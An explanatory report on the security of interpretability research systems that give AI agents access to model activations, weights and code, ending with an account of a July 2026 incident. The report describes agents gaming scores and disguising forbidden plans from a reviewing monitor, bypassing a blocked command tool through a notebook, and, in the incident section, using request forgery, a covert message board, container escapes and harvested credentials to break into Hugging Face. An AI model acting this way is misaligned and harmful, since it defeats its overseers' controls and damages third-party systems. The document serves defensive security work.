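# Security of research systems that give AI agents access to model internals

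## How the research system is built and who could harm it

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts that early researchers did this work largely by hand, examining neurons one at a time and noting what each responded to. Researchers now give a growing share of the work to agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by calling tools and reading the results. Such an agent reads the inner state of the model under study, sometimes changes that model, and often runs its own programs on the same machine. Securing a system like this partly involves familiar work on servers and passwords, but it is also unfamiliar because the system's most active user is a program whose next step nobody can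 fully predict.

Researchers already give AI agents access to model internals. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) described an agent that found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. The work grew out of the company's audit of Claude Opus 4 before release. With *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviours and an investigator agent with optional tools that read or alter a model's internal numbers. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which searches a model for parts that respond to a given topic, then proposes and tests explanations of what they do.

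### Weights, activations and the case for using agents

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model in the experiment below, has about nine billion weights. They stay the same from one question to the next and are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular moment.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network computes an update from these lists and adds it to them, so a list deep in the network is the starting list plus the updates from all the layers before it. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Processing a new sentence produces new activations but does not change the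 model's weights.

People can't easily interpret these lists. One common aid is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a very long list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given token. The few nonzero features often match something recognisable, such as text in Portuguese or a tax form. But a single layer of Gemma can have a dictionary of 131,072 features, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando argue that knowing where to look has become a bottleneck.

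One reason to use agents is that they are cheap enough to search widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that their agents cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives another reason, which is that safety research has to keep pace now that AI has begun to help build AI.

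Pressure to look inside models is also growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for other organisations, points out that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, and concludes that outside evaluators need access to internals too. If laboratories agree, more people and machines will have that access.

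Whether agents make good use of access to internals is less settled. In AuditBench, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which worked only by prompting, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that used the internals helped on one easier class of models (46.9% against 40.2%), made little difference on another, and in one case lowered overall success to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a stronger one might do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with a tool for translating activations into plain text beat their baselines on a different auditing test. Access to internals creates security risks whether or not it yields findings, so a laboratory should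 be able to say what it expects to gain.

### One experiment from question to stored result

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) sets agents a task that illustrates most parts of a research system. A researcher wants to know, for example, which feature in a given layer of Gemma represents Portuguese. The agent receives a description of the concept, the names of the model to study and the autoencoder, and where in the network to look. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the replies. In this benchmark, the harness was Cursor or Codex, both built for writing software.

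The agent writes some texts that express the concept and others that could be mistaken for it in a careless search, then sends up to 64 at a time to a function named `probe_sae`. The program that responds acts as a tool server, which offers functions for an agent to call. (The Model Context Protocol, an open standard introduced in November 2024, is a common way to connect agents and tool servers.) This server has a scoped interface, meaning that it exposes a fixed list of functions and does not run arbitrary code from the agent.

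The tool server sends the agent's texts to the model process, a program that loads the weights from a store of checkpoints and holds them in memory. The model process runs the texts and records the activations, the autoencoder converts the activations to features, and the tool server returns the strongest features with their ranks. The agent then compares candidates and writes more targeted texts. It can repeat this any number of times before submitting a single feature number.

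A separate evaluator then tests that feature on texts the agent never saw. It also tries steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations in mid-computation:

h ← h + αd

Here h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. An automated judge rates how far the model's output moves towards the concept. Such scores go into a results store, the files or database from which people later draw conclusions. The best agents came close to the human-curated reference at separating texts (92.91 against 98.92) but fell far behind at steering (31.47 against 57.75). Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

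Few research systems are this closed. InterpAgent works in a code session, a live Python environment where the agent writes a program, runs it and keeps the variables for the next step. This setup uses parts that outsiders maintain. Its interpretability libraries come from package sources, and the sample texts for its experiments came from a public collection on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

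In Chen and colleagues' system, five agents work in parallel on one fault in a small model, such as its tendency to flatter. Each agent reads the literature and writes a program that trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A language model monitor reads the code before it runs. An evaluator scores the changed weights, and the result goes to a forum where the other agents can build on it. Each agent starts every round afresh, apart from a memory file of what it has tried.

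| | Tan and colleagues | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent works with | One probe function and a workspace | Python with interpretability libraries | Web search, a shared forum, its own training programs |
| Own code beside the model | No | Yes | Yes, after a monitor approves it |
| Stored weights change | No | No | Yes |
| Who scores the outcome | A separate evaluator | The system itself, on seven metrics | A separate evaluator |

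The last part of the system is the network, which connects the other parts to each other and perhaps to the internet. Tan and colleagues turned off external access to keep the comparison fair and stop agents from finding the answers. Chen and colleagues left it on for their main runs, then tried one run without it and detected no loss in performance. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that some researchers leave internet access on out of habit rather than need.

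Many designs also run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine it. In *Automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a sandbox and put the scoring on a remote server. Separating the scoring from the agent matters for the results as well as for security, because an agent that can reach its scorer can change its own score.

### Three permissions and what they put at risk

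An agent in such a system may hold up to three permissions. Permission to read activations lets it choose inputs and see the intermediate numbers the model computes from them. Permission to edit weights lets it change the model's learned numbers, either by further training or directly. The change lasts, so everyone who later loads that checkpoint gets the altered model, whereas steering affects only the current run. Permission to execute code lets the agent run programs it has written.

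Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* distinguishes systems that only extract information from systems built to intervene. The research agenda proposes an agent that intervenes. When a doctor objects to an assumption behind a diagnosis, the agent chooses an editing method and permanently corrects the model. The distinction between extracting and intervening is useful to researchers but less so for security, because an agent that can run code may be able to intervene even if its system was built only to extract information. A program running beside the model can do whatever the machine allows, which may well include reading activations and editing weights unless someone has restricted it. Tan and colleagues' agents cannot edit the weights because their interface provides no way to do so, whereas an agent with a code session may leave them alone only because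 its task does not require editing them.

Three things need protecting, and how much each matters depends on the experiment.

Anyone can download Gemma's weights, so their secrecy doesn't matter. Secrecy became a serious concern when Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. A thief would have gained a highly capable model that had not yet been through most of the alignment training meant to make it safe. Chen and colleagues let the agent create training data but not propose new training methods. They did this to keep the work cheap and fast, but it also left the agent with less to misuse.

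The system exists to produce results, so their accuracy is always at stake. If an audit wrongly clears a model, people may release it. An audit can be wrong without any tampering. Barez and colleagues warn that a single model used to produce explanations can repeat the same systematic error across every feature it analyses, whereas a group of human investigators would be somewhat independent of one another.

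The third concern is the safety of connected systems, meaning the machines, accounts and services that the research system can reach, inside or outside the organisation. Their owners may have no interest in interpretability and may not know that the experiment is running. In Tan and colleagues' set-up, which uses a public model and has no outside connection, nearly all the risk is to the results. If the same agent had a code session, a private checkpoint and internet access, all three would be at risk.

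### Who or what could do the harm

An outside attacker has no legitimate access and must gain it through a flaw in a server or with a stolen credential (a password, key or token that proves to a service what its holder may do). An insider misuses access they already have. Insiders are hard to stop because their credentials are valid and much of what they do looks like their normal work.

An attacker can use hostile content without ever logging in, by leaving text where an agent will read it and wrongly follow it as an instruction. This is usually called prompt injection. Research agents can easily encounter it, since Chen and colleagues' agents run a new web search before each proposal, and auditing agents read the output of models that are already under suspicion. Compromised software, such as a package or model file that someone has tampered with, can do damage as soon as a program loads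 it, even if no agent reads it.

All these cases involve a person who wants something they should not have. An agent that oversteps can do comparable damage even when everyone involved appears to want the task done.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes incidents from an internal log. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent searched the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. Neither involves hostile reasoning.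 Requests rarely list everything that is off limits, and the agent's credentials often permit more than the task requires, so each step looks like sensible problem-solving and no technical control stops it.

Research agents usually work towards a score, which can lead to reward hacking, where an agent scores well by a route the designers did not intend. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Cheating can do much more harm than distorting a leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, with no human directing them, largely because they were trying to cheat on a test.

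Overeagerness no longer seems to explain all of this behaviour. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a possible cause of dangerous actions, though it wrote around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not see this in practice. By December 2026, Lindsey was including attempts to cover up disallowed actions in his list of things Claude and other systems had done. A cover-up does not prove that an agent has an independent goal, since it may hide a shortcut for the same reason it took one, to get the task accepted. Anthropic says the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That seems right for protecting weights and connected systems, but it helps less with protecting research results. Researchers can usually ask an agent that has merely made a mistake what it did, but they need to check the account of an agent that hides its shortcuts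 against records it could not alter.

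## What reading, editing and running code each allow

An agent works on a model through an interface, which limits the harm the agent can do more reliably than the agent's instructions do. Governance researchers use the term structured access for when a model's owner keeps the weights and lets other people use the model in controlled ways. Levels of access range from sampling the model's outputs, to reading or changing its internals through a service, to holding a copy of the weights. A 2023 report by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined what outside researchers need. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the report called for research interfaces that open up more of the model than commercial ones do.

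Most research systems for agents fall in the middle of this range. They differ in what the agent sends, which machine processes it, what the agent receives back and what else it can access.

### Fixed tools, and training without the user's code

The narrowest design gives the agent a short list of tools and a limit on how often it may use them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the activations of models finetuned on one narrow subject with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random text. The differences still pointed to the subject, and steering a finetuned model with them made it write text resembling its finetuning data. The agent had to identify the subject from these results and a limited number of questions to the models, and it did significantly better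 than agents that could only prompt the models.

An agent like this sends a tool name and a few arguments, and the researchers' code does the computation and returns the result. The agent can't use the tools to reach anything else unless one of them has a flaw. The budget also limits how much the agent can extract, although the first few results may already contain the sensitive part.

Seer, an open-source framework for interpretability agents, loads the model on a machine rented from the cloud company Modal. In its scoped mode, researchers define an agent's tools by writing a file of Python functions and marking the ones the agent may call. One example exposes two functions. The first returns the model's number of layers, width and vocabulary size. The second runs a text through Gemma and returns the average of the last layer's activations. Functions can return only data that fits JSON,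 a plain format for numbers, text and lists, so the agent never receives the model itself as an object it can manipulate.

In this mode, the agent runs on the researcher's own machine. Seer can present the functions as MCP tools or as a Python library, which the agent imports into programs it writes. With the library, the agent runs its own code on the researcher's machine rather than on the rented machine that holds the model. The scoped interface protects the rented machine and the weights, but the safety of the researcher's files and accounts depends on the limits the harness sets.

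A scoped interface restricts an agent only as much as its most permissive function does. If a researcher wants to avoid adding more functions and exposes one that runs any program it receives as text, the agent can do almost anything, even though the list of functions is still short.

Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets users edit a model without letting them run code on the machines that hold its weights. The user's program runs on the user's own computer, sending training examples and requesting standard operations, such as calculating how the weights should change, applying the change or sampling from the result. The company's own code carries out these operations. This makes the service much easier to secure, because an attacker has to find a flaw in how it handles data and can't simply send it a program.

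At launch, Tinker trained a small add-on for each user and left the shared weights alone. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, this relies on a simple identity:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The service can keep W fixed, store each user's change ΔW separately and apply it only for that user. This protects other users from the change, but the change can still be harmful. Someone can weaken a model's refusals with training examples alone, so the service still needs rules about what people may train.

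### From a graph of operations to ordinary Python

Many experiments alter a model's computation partway through in ways that no short list of ready-made functions covers. NNsight, a Python library that began at Northeastern University, is for these experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that runs them on models too large for most researchers to host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring under 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even though much better open models were available by then. They suspected that the engineering needed to run large models was part of the reason.

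In the original design, NNsight recorded the operations in the researcher's program as an intervention graph and sent NDIF the graph instead of the program. The graph describes what internal values to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, is given the prompt "The truth is the". The graph fetches the input to part of layer 16, selects three neurons at the last token, sets them to 10 and saves the model's output. The model then continues the sentence with "lie".

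A graph of this kind is data, so a server can inspect all of it before running anything. It can check, for instance, that no step depends on its own result. NDIF enforced a whitelist of permitted operations and refused direct access to the weights. Researchers could still simulate a weight change through the graph. This can work because, by the identity above, adding ΔWx to a layer's output has the same effect as changing W by ΔW.

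These restrictions allowed many people to use one loaded model at once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system in which researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Running arbitrary code makes it unsafe to share a model, so each Garçon user needs a separate running copy, which is expensive. Petals, another system they compare, spreads a model across volunteers' machines and sends activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. The researcher's code stays on that computer, but the transfers are slow and each intervention sends activations outside the service.

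A graph server still has a larger attack surface than a service that accepts no user operations. NNsight wrapped all 217 basic operations on arrays of numbers in PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to build neural networks, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in any operation the server permits. But work on activations mostly needs simple arithmetic, which leaves little room for malicious code. For a public model, the convenience probably outweighs the risk. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that companies could also adopt the design for private models and still keep the weights secret, but their argument was about the graph, and NNsight now works differently.

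By April 2026, NNsight's guide for AI agents described a different mechanism. The library extracts the user's block of code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it, then continues with the actual values. Ordinary Python conditions and loops work inside the block. According to the page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, users can write "ordinary Python against any internal value". They can run the same block on NDIF by changing one option.

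NDIF therefore now receives code. In January 2026, starting with version 0.5.16, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed the library to send functions as source code instead of bytecode, the compiled form that Python uses internally. The change was meant to let a researcher and the server use different versions of Python. The same update lets researchers send their own modules with a request. Source code is easier to read than bytecode but much harder to vet than a graph, because what a program does can depend on values that it computes only while running.

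NDIF returns the values that the user's code marks for saving. It also returns anything the code prints, as log messages, so an operator who wants to control what data leaves the system has to filter the log as well as the results. Since the January update, the server can also send a function back to the researcher's machine, which runs it and uploads the values, so the researcher has to trust the server too.

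The server seems to restrict what submitted code can use, since NNsight's technical documentation has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote execution. But a list of allowed modules is a weaker limit than a list of allowed operations. Python offers many routes to the same function, and engineers have long found it hard to confine Python code from inside the process that runs it. The page for version 0.8.4 doesn't describe the server's restrictions. Anyone can set up an NDIF server because its code is public, but a laboratory setting one up for a private checkpoint should test the current restrictions and not rely on the published account of the graph.

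### Live notebooks

In the full mode of Seer, the agent gets a Jupyter notebook on the machine that holds the model. A notebook is a document made of cells of code that can be run one at a time. The agent can run any Python code there and gets back text, errors and images. It could reach the loaded weights, the files on the machine and any credentials the researcher has put there. One worked example, which compares two versions of Google's Gemini, supplies keys or tokens for four outside services.

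Full access can also undermine the design of an experiment. Seer has a setting that hides the model's name to avoid biasing the investigation, but the worked example for this setting uses a full notebook. An agent that can run code beside the model and its files may well be able to identify the model, so the blinding depends partly on the agent not looking for clues to its identity.

The rented machine at least keeps this activity off the researcher's own computer. Seer also offers a local notebook for studying models through their makers' online interfaces. Seer's developers say the notebook runs in the user's own environment, not in a sandbox.

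Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has a research agent called Scribe. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* explains that Scribe connects through MCP to a Jupyter kernel, the process that runs a notebook's cells and keeps their variables in memory. The company has released a basic version of the notebook tool that works with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. If someone starts the kernel under their own account on an ordinary workstation, the agent can access whatever that account can.

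| Interface | What the agent sends | Where it executes | What returns | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeted tools | A tool name and arguments | The researchers' own code | A limited number of results | What the tools expose |
| Scoped sandbox | Arguments to chosen functions | Functions beside the model, agent on the researcher's machine | JSON data | What the functions expose, and the researcher's machine if the harness allows |
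| Tinker | Training examples and standard requests | The service's own code | Training measurements and generated text | The user's own add-on to the model |
| NDIF, original design | A graph of permitted operations | The shared model server | Saved values | Activations and gradients, but not weights directly |
| NDIF, current design | Python source code | The shared model server | Saved values and printed text | Internal values, and anything the server fails to restrict |
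| Full sandbox | Any Python code | The rented machine with the model | Text, errors and images | Weights, files and credentials on that machine |
| Scribe's notebook | Any Python code | Wherever the user starts the kernel | Text, errors and images | Whatever the kernel's account can reach |

### Why a block on one tool did not stop the agent

Goodfire saw agents try to install software packages through their built-in command-line tool. When their permission settings blocked this, the agents realised that they could install packages through the notebook instead. Goodfire does not say how often this happened and reports no damage from it. The company warns that, without a sandbox or extra checks, an agent with a notebook can also get around a coding agent's default limits on commands and on reading and writing files.

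The command-line check itself worked. A coding agent's harness checks each command against a set of rules before running it. The notebook server is a separate program, and the harness receives only a request to run a cell. If the user has allowed the notebook tool, the harness passes the cell on without applying the command-line rules to its contents. The kernel then runs the cell with the rights of the account that started the kernel, and the operating system has no record of the harness's rules.

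An agent's real permissions are therefore the union of what all its tools can do:

P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

Each P is the set of actions that one tool makes possible. If package installation is removed from P₁ but remains in P₂, the agent can still install packages. The removal may even do some harm, because a person who reads only the command-line settings will think the agent is more confined than it is.

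The missing property is what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every attempt to reach a resource has to pass a check, whichever route it takes. The usual way to achieve this is to restrict the resource rather than the tool. For example, if the machine can't connect to any package site, an agent can't download a package from one with either tool. A laboratory could also have a program read each notebook cell before the cell runs. That would catch an agent that takes the obvious route, but it is weaker protection because the same action can be written in so many ways in Python.

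Agents that do this may simply be overeager, since an error message can show that one route has failed without making clear that the user objects to the outcome. A clearer refusal might stop some agents. But anyone adding a tool to a research system should consider what it can do, not only what it is for, because an agent may use it in ways nobody planned.

### What reading reveals and what an edit leaves behind

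Reading leaves the model unchanged, but activations carry information about the model, its training and the text it is processing. Minder and colleagues' agent worked out the subject of a model's extra training without seeing the training data. A company that trains a model on confidential documents might let an outside auditor read activations without realising that they could reveal what the documents were about.

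On a shared server, read access for one person's experiment could expose someone else's prompts unless the service keeps them apart. NNsight normally gives each block of code only the activations for its own prompts, but a researcher can also add a block without a prompt, which can access the whole batch. This is useful when all the prompts belong to the same researcher. If a service mixed several people's prompts in a batch, it would have to prevent such a block from accessing them all.

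Readings can also help someone attack the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues caution that greater transparency may help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities. NNsight gives access to gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal value would change an output. An attacker can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, which is far more efficient than trial and error. Someone who collects enough readings may also be able to reconstruct or imitate parts of a private model, so the amount of activation data that leaves the system matters too.

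Edits can outlast the experiment they were made for. Suppose an agent changes some weights in a loaded model to test whether they cause flattery, then stops without restoring them. The next researcher whose request goes to the same process will measure a different model from the one named in their notes, and its answers may not look wrong. If the agent also saved the altered weights over the shared checkpoint, restarting the process won't restore the original model.

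By default, NNsight's editing function creates a separate edited version of the model and leaves the original unchanged. An optional setting edits the model in place, and every later run uses the edited model until someone clears the edit. These edits are stored interventions on activations, so a single command removes them. But an agent that can run arbitrary code may be able to overwrite the weights themselves, and the dependable repair is then to reload them from a checkpoint the agent could not change.

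Some designs keep one experiment's changes from affecting others by storing each change apart from the shared weights, as Tinker did at launch. Others give each experiment its own running copy of the model, as Garçon does. Seer also starts a fresh machine for an experiment and can save the machine's state to restore later. But it keeps downloaded models in storage that later runs reuse, so a laboratory should make sure agents can't write to that storage. Otherwise, an agent could alter a model that a later run would use.

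### When a narrow interface is enough

Researchers have good reasons to want wide interfaces. Goodfire says its biggest lesson from several months of using research agents was to give them direct access to a live notebook. An agent that works through scripts may wait minutes for a large model to load, hit a trivial error and have to start over. In a notebook, the model stays in memory and the agent reruns only the cell that failed. The notebook also keeps code, figures and notes together. Agents that worked with scripts tended to leave many nearly identical files, which slowed down the people checking the results.

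The other reason is that nobody can list in advance every function an open-ended experiment will need. In one early test, Goodfire gave Scribe some example code for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it found, which human researchers had already reported, responds to genes for ribosomal RNA. In another test, Scribe steered an image generator with the difference between its activations for smiling and frowning faces. A short list of functions written beforehand would probably not have served both experiments.

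Goodfire chose these examples from its own work and didn't compare Scribe with an agent limited to fixed functions. The examples are good evidence that notebooks are useful, but they don't show how much less the agent could have done with a narrower interface.

The main security advantage of narrow interfaces is that people can understand them. A reviewer can read ten functions and state fairly confidently what an agent could do with them, which nobody can do for an open Python session. The logs are also easier to check, because a request for one layer's activations on one text means the same thing every time. A server can count these requests and refuse any beyond what the experiment needs. None of this helps if the functions handle bad input carelessly, but a reviewer has much less code to examine.

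Much useful work fits within these limits. Tan and colleagues' agents needed only one function to search for features. In one of Seer's worked examples, an agent audits another model through five functions that let it set the model's standing instructions, send a message, read the reply, fetch the transcript or start over. A separate model with no tools then scores the transcript. Narrow interfaces also suit benchmarks of known methods, repeated measurements over many prompts, steering within set strengths and training with standard objectives.

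Fixed tool lists are poorly suited to developing methods. An agent inventing a new kind of intervention needs to try things that its list doesn't contain. An agent investigating why a measurement looks wrong also needs to go beyond the list, since the fault may be in the code behind one of its functions. Seer's developers make a similar distinction, recommending full notebooks for exploration and scoped access for controlled experiments.

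A laboratory can often use both, at different stages. Agents can explore with a full notebook on a public model, in a disposable sandbox that holds no valuable credentials. Researchers then turn the methods that worked into functions, and expose only those functions on the private checkpoint. They could adapt Seer's short programs for extracting activations and steering. This approach takes some extra time, because a method that works on one model often needs adjusting for another, and a person has to revise the functions each time. Some questions also concern behaviour that only the private model has. If an agent has to explore that model freely, the laboratory can't rely on the interface for protection and has to confine the machine that runs the agent's code.

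## Sandboxes, network limits and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Engineers usually confine an agent's code with several layers of isolation, and each layer depends on assumptions about the others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past enough of these layers to break into Hugging Face. The agents were running in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, not in an interpretability system, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. But the sandboxes used many of the same parts as a system that lets an agent run code beside a model, and OpenAI and outside investigators have since described in unusual detail what went wrong.

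### What each layer assumes about the others

The innermost layer is often a container, which gives a group of programs their own view of a machine's files, processes and network, and normally hides everything else. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. A container protects the machine only if the kernel has no flaw that the programs inside can exploit, and if nobody has given the container extra privileges. Interpretability work adds some risk because a container that uses a graphics processor has to communicate with the processor's driver, part of which runs in the shared kernel.

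A virtual machine adds a second kernel. Software called a hypervisor simulates a whole computer, and the agent's programs run on that computer's own operating system. An agent that breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine controls only the simulated computer. To reach the real one, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, which usually exposes much less to attack than a full kernel does. Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory than containers, although lightweight versions called micro virtual machines reduce both. They also need a connection to the outside, such as a channel that delivers the agent's tool calls, and the program at the other end must treat everything it receives from the virtual machine as untrusted.

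Network rules, rather than either of these layers, control which other computers the agent can contact. It is best to enforce them on equipment outside the sandbox, so that an agent that takes over its own machine still can't change them. A simple rule allows or refuses a connection according to its destination. It can't control what a permitted service does with a request after accepting it, so the protection depends on how secure the permitted services are.

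Packages are the usual reason for having such a list. Research code needs a lot of outside software, and many laboratories supply it through an internal package mirror, a server that keeps copies of public packages. If the mirror doesn't have a package, it fetches it from the internet. This is much safer than letting every sandbox contact public sites. But the mirror has to accept requests from untrusted agents and also has to reach the internet, which creates an indirect route even where the rules forbid a direct one:

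agent → mirror → internet

The agent needs its connection to the mirror to install anything, and the mirror needs its connection to the internet to fetch new packages. Whether these connections together give the agent internet access depends on the mirror's software. If the agent can make the mirror request any address, the network rules no longer confine the agent. A laboratory can remove this risk by filling the mirror with approved packages in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet, but someone then has to add each new package by hand.

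Several layers protect a system best when they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating each of two layers. If the layers are independent, its chance of defeating both is 1 in 10,000. If one flaw in a shared service opens both, the chance is 1 in 100 again. The number of agents matters too. If n agents each have a probability p of finding a way out, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

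1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a sandbox that seems adequate for one agent may not be for a large experiment. If the agents can also exchange messages, a single escape is enough to give all of them a way out.

### The warnings from May to July

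OpenAI's technical report describes a research environment in which each run had its own container with a command line, Python and other tools. OpenAI controlled network access separately, and the rules varied between workloads. Some agents had no internet access, while others could view web content through a controlled cache. Many could install packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network, and many workloads shared a single credential for it.

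In ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the incident, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a piece of software. If it succeeds, it can read a flag, a piece of secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking.

Agents had begun misusing Artifactory in May, during ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't download without internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. This type of attack, in which someone gets a server to send a request that they can't send themselves, is called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

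Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The credential they used to install packages also let them upload files, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

By 26 May, agents had got request forgery to work and reached the internet. On the same day, agents in another workload, which had controlled web access, used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this relay played a part in the July attack. Around this time, an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

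A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens. The server accepted a forged token and issued a valid one with administrator rights, which the agents used to run their own scripts on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

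This was probably the best chance to prevent the incident, because the people who investigated the alert had correctly worked out what was happening. An alert about hacking may be easy to discount when it comes from a hacking test. If a standing rule had required any run to stop once an agent crossed its network boundary, the on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the alert was.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders then found an unauthorised account and scripts on the server, and concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes, built a replacement and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand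 what the agents' communication meant.

Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the agents that created the next board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board was active. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, had risen sharply during one of that model's training runs. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the model had learned it. A team that cleans up after an agent also needs to check whether the agent has been learning from the fault.

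### From the package server to Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its cyber classifiers turned off for the test.

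Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt Artifactory to reach a public web page. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could create folders on the server that other agents could see. It put a request for help in a folder's name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

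On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines hosting them. One then tried to contact the internet directly, but the network rules blocked it. It reached the internet instead through Artifactory, a shared service that the rules permitted.

Agents also took over a benchmark application that a customer was running on Modal, the cloud company, but they did not compromise Modal's own platform. The application gave them a more convenient base on the internet.

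The agents then turned to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the site and posted them to the message board so that agents in other runs could use them too.

Hugging Face processes the datasets its users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded one that made a processing machine reveal its configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. That afternoon, another malicious dataset made a machine run an agent's commands. In both cases, the software followed references or instructions inside the upload instead of treating it as data. Hugging Face later closed the code-execution routes.

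The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers, the machines that do this processing. There they found more credentials for cloud accounts, databases, and the company's internal network, messaging platform and source code. They went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data, including files from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym.

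About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Luck, as well as Hugging Face's defences, may therefore have limited the damage.

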